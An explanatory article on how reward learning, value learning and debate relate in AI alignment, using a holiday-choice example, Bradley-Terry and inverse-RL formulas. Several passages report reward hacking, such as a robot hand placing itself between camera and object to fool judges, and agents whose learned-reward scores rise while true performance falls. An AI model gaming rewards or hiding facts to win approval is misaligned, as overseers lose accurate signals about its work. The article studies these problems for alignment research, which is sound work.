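# How reward learning, value learning and debate-based training relate in AI alignment

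## What is learned: values, judgments or verdicts

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want them to do. Researchers mostly treat it as a learning problem, in which they collect data about what people want and adjust the system until its behaviour fits. Value learning, reward learning and debate all take this approach but start from different data. Value learning mainly uses what people do to infer what they care about. In reward learning, people score or compare a system's outputs, and developers train a second system, the reward model, to predict those judgments. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, whose verdict on who won becomes the training signal.

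All three can be used in reinforcement learning. The system being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer for a chatbot or a camera image into a movement for a robot. The policy produces an output and receives a number for it (the reward), and a training algorithm then makes high-reward outputs more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem into learning what to achieve, which means getting the reward right, and learning how to achieve it, which reinforcement learning handles.

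### Why nobody writes the goal down

In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows a formula over pixels and joint angles that means "clean". A programmer could reward an empty tabletop instead, but then the robot could earn full reward by sweeping the dishes onto the floor. Machine translation has the same problem with its standard quality score, BLEU. Leike and colleagues point out that BLEU is a poor proxy for good translation, and that systems that optimise it directly produce degenerate text.

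A further difficulty is that values come mixed with facts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) illustrates this with a rule that mentions gender. Any system that follows the rule must recognise gender, and Buolamwini and Gebru had found commercial classifiers that misclassified the gender of 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. A system relying on such a classifier would have misapplied even a well-written rule.

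So researchers turn to data. Machine learning is good at picking one hypothesis out of a vast number. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on the most demanding form of value learning, gives this as the reason to hope that data can supply a specification that careful thought cannot. One reader objected that somebody still has to specify which data counts and how to interpret it, and can get that wrong too. The essay's author largely agreed. The objection applies to all three approaches, which differ in where they put that decision.

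### One notation for three approaches

Let x be an output: an answer, a travel plan, a robot's movement. Three quantities then cover most of what follows.

- V(x) is how good x is by the person's own values.
- J(x, c) is the person's judgment of x after seeing some context c.
- Ĵ(x, c), read "J-hat", is a learned model's prediction of J(x, c).

Training pushes the policy towards outputs with a high Ĵ, or with a high J where a person judges the outputs directly. Nobody can observe V, so it enters training only through an estimate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", so V is not a record of impulses. If a question has a right answer and the person wants that answer, V(x) is high when x is correct, which is why so many experiments use mathematics or puzzles with known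 solutions.

The context c needs its own symbol because the same person judges the same output x differently after seeing different things. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, showed them a debate between two AI systems, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants heard a single AI system argue for one answer, a set-up called consultancy, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

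*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) discusses the question "Where should I go on vacation?", with Alaska and Bali as the two opening answers. Like most questions about what someone wants, it mixes fact and taste. It serves here as a running example for comparing the approaches.

A value learner would begin with the person's behaviour, such as their past bookings, what they paid for sunshine and whether they came home early from somewhere cold. From this record it would estimate V for Alaska, for Bali and for places that nobody has asked about. In ambitious value learning, the estimate is an explicit utility function, which assigns a number to every course of events. A system that maximised this function should be able to do better for people than they could do for themselves. The closest technique in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers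 a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. Narrow value learning has a smaller aim, such as learning enough about this person's taste in travel to book a good trip. *Value Learning*, the series that includes the essay on the ambitious form, presents that form as a way to avoid catastrophe and then, because it is difficult, reopens the question of why an AI system should have a utility function at all.

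For reward learning, the developers would show the person two short travel plans, one for each place, and ask which is better. They would repeat this with many pairs and fit Ĵ to the answers. Here c contains only the question and the plans. If the plan for Bali leaves out the price of the flight, the person judges without it, unless they happen to think of it. Developers fit Ĵ because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their systems' interactions with the environment and used the fitted reward function to score the rest.

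In a debate, one system would propose Alaska and the other Bali. Each would try to show the person what is wrong with the other's answer (for instance, a passport that will not arrive in time), and the person would pick a winner. The data consists of transcripts and verdicts. The person still supplies J, as in reward learning, but the context comes from two competing systems, each of which gains by mentioning what the other left out. Debate can also include reward learning. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training reward predictors to judge most of the debates. Such a predictor is also a Ĵ, with the transcript as its context.

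Value learning and reward learning are not as distinct as their names suggest. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), learning from preferences and inverse reinforcement learning both aim to recover a person's hidden reward function, the first from stated preferences and the second from behaviour. Christiano and colleagues likewise treat their reward function as a hidden factor that explains the person's comparisons. On this reading, Ĵ is an estimate of V, but only to the extent that J follows V. Keeping separate symbols makes that assumption explicit.

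Irving and colleagues explain the three approaches by how hard the task is for a person. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and a system can learn by watching them. Comparisons suit tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a robot with an unfamiliar body do a backflip. People can neither perform the hardest tasks nor judge them without help, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. Debate is a proposal for giving the judge that help.

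### Three places where error enters

For a single output, put V, J and Ĵ on one scale and the error of the learned signal splits into two parts:

V(x) − Ĵ(x, c) = [V(x) − J(x, c)] + [J(x, c) − Ĵ(x, c)]

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the whole difference between the true objective and the reward used in training the "proxy gap". Splitting it is worthwhile because the two parts have different causes and different remedies. (The size of the numbers matters less than the order they put outputs in. If V ranks Bali above Alaska and Ĵ does the reverse, training pushes the wrong way.)

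The gap between V and J is the difference between what is good for the person and what the person approves. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with people judging flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because people could not distinguish this from a grasp in the images. The judges honestly reported what they saw, and a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have repeated their mistake. Better images might have fixed this case, but Casper and colleagues also cite work in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

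The gap between J and Ĵ is prediction error. The reward model was trained on a limited number of judgments, and it is least reliable on outputs unlike its training data. Developers can measure this error by comparing the model's predictions with people's actual judgments. Irving and colleagues note that this can be done for debate by showing the same debate to the person and the predictor. Developers can't measure the gap between V and J as directly, except on questions with a known answer.

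The size of the second gap depends on where Ĵ comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit it to human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI model provides the ratings, and Wang and colleagues observe that the reward inherits that model's blind spots and its biases about language. A third method replaces judgment with a program that checks the answer. This removes the person's opinion from the reward, but the program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores as well as a sound solution.

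The third gap opens during training. Ĵ may be accurate on the outputs the policy produces at the start and badly wrong on a few rare ones. Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring outputs, whether they are very good or Ĵ overrates them. As optimisation gets stronger, the overrated outputs can crowd out the good ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small numerical model that has only a few possible outputs and exactly known true rewards. Its faulty reward stays fixed and overrates some poor outputs that are rare at first. As optimisation against this reward increases, the average true reward climbs from about 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to about 0.40. If the system instead selects outputs by their score, true reward peaks at about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. The model leaves out the dynamics of neural-network training, so its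 numbers can't be used to predict how a real system will behave, but the rise and fall have appeared in real systems.

Leike and colleagues reproduce an early case from Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent went up while the actual game score collapsed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge and no opponent to point out errors. Reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, and the judge's decisions tracked correctness less and less well.

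Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. A policy can also fail to maximise a correct reward, for example because it explored too little. Changing whether the system learns values, judgments or verdicts would not fix this second problem, which Leike and colleagues list separately as the "reward-result gap".

Each approach addresses a different part of the problem. Value learning tries to learn V directly, without asking for judgments, but it has to infer what people care about from what they do. Standard reward learning accepts the gap between V and J and tries to narrow the one between J and Ĵ. Debate tries to narrow the gap between V and J by improving c. If people judge every debate, the gap between J and Ĵ disappears. The third gap remains, because a policy can learn to exploit a person's errors just as it exploits a reward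 model's.

### Four ways to read a verdict

Suppose the person reads the debate and picks Bali. That verdict might stand in for the truth. Irving and colleagues intend something close to this when they tell the judge to choose the debater who gave the most true, useful information. But the verdict covers both whether the passport will arrive in time, which is a matter of fact, and whether this person would be happier in the heat, which is much less so.

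It might instead stand in for a present preference, meaning what the person wants today, based on whatever came to mind. Many of the comparisons behind reward models are probably of this kind. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair, which may be enough time to judge a robot's gait.

A third possibility is considered judgment, which is what the person would conclude after hearing the relevant facts and arguments and thinking them through. Philosophers call the ideal end point of such thinking reflective equilibrium. Considered judgment is the most ambitious reading and the closest to V as defined above.

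A verdict might instead reflect only what persuaded the person. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers reworked one side's speeches with rhetorical devices such as jargon or added length. The reworked side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Across all the devices together, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the reworked side.

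These readings can agree, since a good argument may persuade someone of a truth that they would also accept on reflection. It then hardly matters which one the training signal contains. The informative cases are those where the readings differ, and some are harder to find than others. Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether verdicts follow the truth, and they can test for persuasion by giving the better rhetoric first to one side and then to the other. Asking the same person again a week later would show how far a preference was only momentary. Considered judgment is the hardest to check, because no experimenter can give a person every relevant fact and unlimited time before asking what they want.

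## Inferring values from what people do

A person who books a holiday gives evidence of what they want without being asked to judge anything. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases, an approach called revealed preference. The machine learning counterpart, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from behaviour.

### From choices to a reward function

Ng and Russell (2000) first formalized the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The researcher starts with a description of the environment, which covers the situations that can arise (states), the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The researcher also has a record of what the person does in every state, and assumes that the person always acts in the best possible way. The algorithm then looks for rewards that would make those actions the best possible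 ones.

Label the person's chosen action a₁ in every state. Ng and Russell proved that the behaviour is optimal exactly when every alternative action a satisfies

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities for the chosen action and the alternative, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they carry on as before. So the condition requires that, in every state, the chosen action leads to a future at least as good on average as the alternative would.

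Very different rewards can pass this test. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the rewards that pass. They preferred rewards that are small, mostly zero, and make the person's action much better than the next-best one. These rules, which the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes as heuristics, add no evidence about the person.

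### The noisy-rationality formula

People don't always act in the best possible way, so many later methods assume only that better options are more likely to be chosen. The usual version makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × utility). In the notation used so far, where V(x) is how good x is by the person's own values,

P(x) = exp(β × V(x)) / Σ exp(β × V(y))

with the sum running over every option y that the person could have picked. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows how to treat many kinds of human feedback as choices of this sort. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option.

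Suppose a traveller faces the choice between Bali and Alaska on 100 comparable occasions and picks Bali on 73 of them. For two options the formula reduces to

P(Bali) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(Bali) − V(Alaska)]))

and a probability of 0.73 means that β × [V(Bali) − V(Alaska)] is about 1. The record settles only this product. If β is 1, the gap in utility is 1. If β is 0.5, the traveller is more erratic and the gap must be 2 to produce the same record. If β is −1, the gap is −1, which means that the traveller really prefers Alaska and has a tendency to pick the worse option.

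The first two readings rank the destinations in the same order, and the difference between them is harmless if β is the same in everything the traveller does, because doubling every utility changes no ranking. But β can vary. Suppose the same traveller also prefers one hotel to another 73 times in 100, having weighed the destinations carefully (β = 2) but only skimmed the hotel listings (β = 0.5). The utility gap is then 0.5 between the destinations and 2 between the hotels, so the choice of hotel matters four times as much. A system that used one β for both would treat the two choices as equally important. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses this problem for reward models by letting β vary with how reliable each judgment is likely to be.

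Setting β too high is especially risky because a system that overestimates how rational people are draws firm conclusions from a single mistake. Under the formula, one choice of Alaska favours the hypothesis "Alaska is better by 1" over "Bali is better by 1" by a factor of exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 5. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful and that estimating it from data helps.

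### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Most people would dismiss the traveller with β = −1 as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what would justify an algorithm in doing the same. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

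Armstrong and Mindermann then assumed that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could add nothing. Even so, every reward function remains possible, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and produces exactly the observed behaviour. A system that acts on its guess can therefore incur high regret, which is the reward lost by failing to act optimally. Whatever the system does, its regret under some candidate reward function is at least half the greatest regret possible for any behaviour under any reward function.

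Science often faces many theories that fit the same data, and it usually favours the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to the traveller, they are:

- The traveller wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
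- The traveller is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do, down to the missed flight and the sunburn.
- The traveller hates everything they do and is perfectly perverse.

These three explanations are short because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce the behaviour, which any correct explanation must contain. The second, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the traveller takes and 0 to every other action, then adds a planner that picks the action with the highest reward.

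Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward gives another explanation of the same behaviour, because the new reward ranks everything backwards and the new planner works against it. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The case of β = −1 is a small example of this.

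The results about the absurd explanations and the reversed pair are proved for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would have to know that explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify each bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to cover why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

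Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would not single out the sensible explanation. If that explanation were as short as the absurd ones, they would tie, and the reversed pair would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried measures of simplicity that count running time and considered limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward separately, but neither approach ruled out the absurd explanations.

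### Do extra assumptions or other data help?

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that data could settle the rest once a few of these assumptions are in place.

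The smallest such assumption for the traveller is that β is positive. This rules out the perverse reading but doesn't account for repeated mistakes. Suppose the traveller would be happier in Alaska but wrongly believes that it is dark there in June. They pick Bali 73 times in 100, and with β positive the formula implies that they prefer Bali. More observations make the system more confident in the wrong answer, because the formula treats mistakes as random noise and this mistake always favours Bali.

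A better model of human psychology would help. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to include how people treat risk and delay in models of their behaviour. One study they cite, by Chan and colleagues, found that a wrong model of behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. A known bias can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two rewards they valued more, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person reveals their preference by taking the risk and heading for that reward.

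It is hard to know when the model is good enough. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone could realistically build an error-free model of human behaviour, and ask whether a mostly accurate one gives a mostly accurate reward or whether a slight error can ruin the inference. They derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that being wrong about which options the person had can sometimes be catastrophic. For instance, if Alaska was sold out, a person's choice of Bali is no evidence that they preferred it to Alaska.

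Another idea is to learn the model of behaviour from data, along with the reward. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the two in separate steps, and ran into significant practical problems. Learning both at once from a single stream of behaviour is subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Watching people in more situations removes some ambiguity. If a traveller has only ever chosen between warm beaches and cold mountains, offering a cold beach would show whether the warmth or the sea attracts them. But the reversed pair still predicts the same choice in every situation, including this one.

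Evidence about how a person decides can reveal more about their values than their actions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. Inspecting Alice's decision procedure could show which goal she has, since she would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. The observer would still need to know that a variable labelled "cards" really represents cards, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

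Another option is to ask the traveller what they want. Their answers are probably the most useful extra data, but interpreting them requires an assumption about how people's answers relate to their values, just as the formula requires one about their choices. For example, a traveller who is wrong about what Alaska is like in June will make the same mistake when answering as when choosing.

Assumptions about how people choose narrow the range of values that could explain their behaviour, and some of these assumptions are much better supported than others. In everyday uses, errors in them may do little harm, since a traveller who gets the wrong holiday can complain. The errors matter more when a system is supposed to choose better than the person would, because it then has to decide which of the person's choices were mistakes.

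### Letting the person teach

Another oddity of inverse reinforcement learning is that if a robot infers from someone's behaviour that they want coffee in the morning, and adopts the inferred reward as its own, it will want coffee too. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue that the robot should instead have the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, while being uncertain what that reward is.

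"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the problem as a game between a person and a robot. At the start, the reward function is drawn at random and only the person sees it. Both players then act, observe each other's actions, and receive the same payoff, which is the person's reward. The robot treats each of the person's actions as evidence about the reward function and updates its beliefs. Because the person gains when the robot learns, they have a reason to teach it, for instance by showing it where the spare coffee is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out such teaching because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them.

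A small example shows what teaching can add. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ = 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. A person who makes one of each gives up 0.02 but signals that they have no strong preference, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the solution that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the person sends this signal whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower end,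 92 staples are worth 92 × (1 − θ) = 51, the same as the total when the person makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each.

They also ran simulations in which one program guided a robot across a grid and another inferred the rewards. A demonstrator that maximised its own reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the learner discovered little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator visited both good areas, and the learner did significantly better with this demonstrator over 500 random reward settings. The learner did best when it was set to assume that the demonstrator was moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfection, many different rewards predicted the same path.

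None of this avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The robot can read two staples as a sign of low θ only because it assumes a rule that connects θ to what the person makes, and someone who makes staples out of habit would mislead it. The original solution also assumes that both players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible in reality. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much more efficient way to compute solutions and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. That allows for a more realistic rule, but somebody still has to supply one. The cooperative version does give the robot a reason to ask questions and the person a reason to correct it, both of which can expose a bad guess early.

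### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much these problems matter depends on how the inferred values will be used. Rohin Shah, the AI researcher behind the *Value Learning* series, distinguishes an ambitious aim from a narrow one. The ambitious aim is a utility function that defines correct behaviour in every situation. His *What is narrow value learning?* describes the narrow aim as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The narrow aim ranges from learning which food someone likes to learning their life goals and helping them succeed. At its broadest, it is almost the same as the ambitious aim.

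Paul Christiano, who also worked on the preference-learning and debate papers described earlier, uses "narrow" differently. According to a commenter on Shah's essay, Christiano means learning a person's instrumental goals and values, the things they want for the sake of something else. A system that simply imitates a driver's steering counts as narrow value learning for Shah, because it behaves as wanted, but not for Christiano, because it infers no goals. Shah replied that both definitions refer to the same thing, since a system that imitates well enough would have to learn instrumental goals anyway.

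Most work on inverse reinforcement learning has had a narrow aim, such as copying an expert's driving, for which the ambiguity of rewards matters less. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never find out what that reward is. This is enough for copying the expert, but a system meant to outperform the expert has no such guarantee.

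That is one of Shah's main reasons for doubting the ambitious version. To do better than people do for themselves, a system needs a good model of their mistakes, and any such model may be wrong. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggested first learning what kind of life a person wants while they work out their values, perhaps one with a safe place to think and talk. The system would then infer their full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah answered that this also contains a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought it better than most such models, but pointed out that people might ask not to hear an AI system's arguments when hearing them would have served them better.

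Shah's other doubts would remain even with a perfect model of people's mistakes. People have not yet formed standards for judging situations that nobody has encountered, so their past behaviour may contain nothing to extrapolate from. Their goals may also depend on which convincing moral arguments they hear. He raises these difficulties even though he assumes the method has unlimited computing power and can place simulated people in any situation, with false memories if necessary.

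The doubts are weaker if the target is more modest. Shah himself says that a utility function slightly different from the ideal one might still lead to a great future, and another participant in the discussion hoped that a person's most important values would not depend on the order in which they heard arguments. This is an empirical question, and the discussion includes no data on it. The case against ambitious value learning is therefore strongest where a system would act on one inferred utility function without further correction.

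### When means look like ends

Christiano's definition of narrow value learning centres on instrumental goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, AAAI 2026) shows what can go wrong when a system mistakes these for terminal goals, the things people want for their own sake. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and an AI assistant can misread her choice even though she has made no mistake. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

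To show how serious this can be, Marklund and colleagues built an environment with three states. The common state has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. It leads to an intermediate state, which represents the instrumental goal and has a reward of −1. There the system can either stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest rate possible. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the intermediate state, where it gives 1 instead of −1. Staying there earns 1 per step under the learned reward, while going round earns about 0.21. A system that maximises the learned reward will stay at the intermediate state forever and collect a true reward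 of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

This error can arise from the common method of learning from human comparisons. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to consider where each one is heading as well as what it has achieved so far, but the method assumes that they count only the reward already earned. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point and enough comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward equals the future reward that people anticipate, apart from a constant. In the three-state example, this produces the worst outcome even when M is barely above 1, provided it takes long enough to leave the common state. With longer clips, the method recovers a mixture of actual and anticipated reward. This mixture may still produce the worst outcome, because any fixed share of anticipated reward,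 however small, has the same effect once M is large enough and leaving the common state takes long enough.

The theorems about the worst outcome apply only to this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of the error is probably too strict for real settings. They do find a similar pattern in earlier Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it could keep collecting the high learned reward for being on the ladder.

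Their hypothetical example of an AI therapist shows how the problem could arise in more ordinary use. In treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients often practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. Human therapists would favour sessions that achieve the first minute because it leads towards a cure. A system that learned to value that minute for its own sake could keep asking patients for one minute and never move on, since a cured patient would stop coming. The provider could correct this once someone noticed, but the system might then make the same kind of error with another step in the treatment.

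## Predicting which output a person will prefer

Asking people to compare outputs avoids some of the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour, because developers choose what to ask about instead of depending on what a person happens to do. Reward modelling turns these comparisons into a number, but working out what that number measures is harder.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. In the second, a program takes pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared. In the third, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit the judgements collected so far. The updated reward model changes what the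 policy does, which supplies new clips to compare. With a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips.

The method needed few comparisons. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers from people gave results close to those from the true reward. About 900 answers, collected in under an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no written reward. With 1,400 computer-generated answers, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually leads to something good. This confuses means with ends and can trap a system at an intermediate goal, but on these tasks it seems to have helped the policy learn.

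People have to keep supplying comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on early, clumsy behaviour and captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general approach to alignment that could apply to any task and use other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and examples of the desired end state. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, as machine learning has already done with vague concepts such as what makes a picture look like a cat. They also assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

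### From answers to a number

The reward model gives each output a score, Ĵ. To fit the scores to people's answers, developers need a rule that turns two scores into the probability of a choice. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(Bali over Alaska) = exp(Ĵ(Bali)) / [exp(Ĵ(Bali)) + exp(Ĵ(Alaska))]

For a clip of robot behaviour, Ĵ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

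Training then looks for scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose output 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they called the outputs equal, both are ½.

Suppose that 80% of raters pick Bali over Alaska. If the reward model gives both plans the same score, the average loss is 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when Bali's score is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, because the predicted probability that a rater picks Bali is then exactly 80%. At a gap of 3, the loss rises to 0.65 because the predicted probability is about 95%, which makes the loss large for each rater who chose Alaska.

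Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp(Ĵ(Bali)) gives

P(Bali over Alaska) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Ĵ(Bali) − Ĵ(Alaska)]))

This is the noisy-rationality formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with β fixed at 1 and Ĵ in place of V. Fixing β changes little in itself, because we can infer only the product of β and the utility gap from people's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning treats the gap as a measure of how much better Bali is for the person, while in a reward model the gap only has to predict which plan people will pick.

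Suppose that none of these raters knew that the traveller's passport would arrive too late for Bali. The gap of +1.39 still predicts raters' choices correctly, since about 80% of further raters with the same information would also pick Bali. But it may be a poor measure of the traveller's interests. If 90% of raters would pick Alaska once they heard about the passport, the gap with that information included would be −2.20.

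The number also doesn't show how raters differ. It is 1.39 whether everyone leans slightly towards Bali or four-fifths of them love heat and the rest can't bear it. Because each output gets a single score, the formula also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. If 80% prefer Bali to Alaska and 80% prefer Alaska to Norway, the gaps add up to 2.77, and the formula predicts that 94% will prefer Bali to Norway. This is why a few hundred answers can be enough to predict preferences for many more pairs. But if most people prefer Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Norway and Norway to Bali, no set of scores can fit their answers.

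### Comparisons as the target or as evidence

Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a hidden factor behind people's judgments, but they also write of using feedback "to define the task". These two descriptions lead to different conclusions about the passport.

If comparisons define the task, the goal is whatever people approve of. Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents takes this idea furthest. Such an agent chooses the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly, and has no other goal. Its developers need no theory of human error, so they avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a person's values from their mistakes. They can also check the agent's predictions of approval by asking the overseer. If the overseer disapproves of attempts to resist correction, the agent has a reason not to resist.

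When approval is the target, it can't be mistaken. If the raters pick Bali, Bali is the right answer, and the passport matters only if somebody mentions it before they choose. Christiano's proposal reduces this problem by aiming for the rating that the overseer would give after considering an action at length. But developers mostly have quick answers, and using these to estimate slower ones again requires some model of how the person errs. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described an aligned AI system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". A system that left out the passport to win the comparison would earn approval but wouldn't be aligned in this sense.

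A learner can instead treat a person's comparisons as evidence about their values, and that evidence may need correcting. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* also treats pushing a robot away or switching it off as evidence of this kind. The learner can then combine several kinds of evidence and give less weight to answers that there is reason to distrust.

Christiano and colleagues made a small correction of this sort by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. If 80% of all answers favour Bali, this assumption implies that 83% of the attentive answers do, which raises the gap from 1.39 to 1.61 without any change in the answers themselves.

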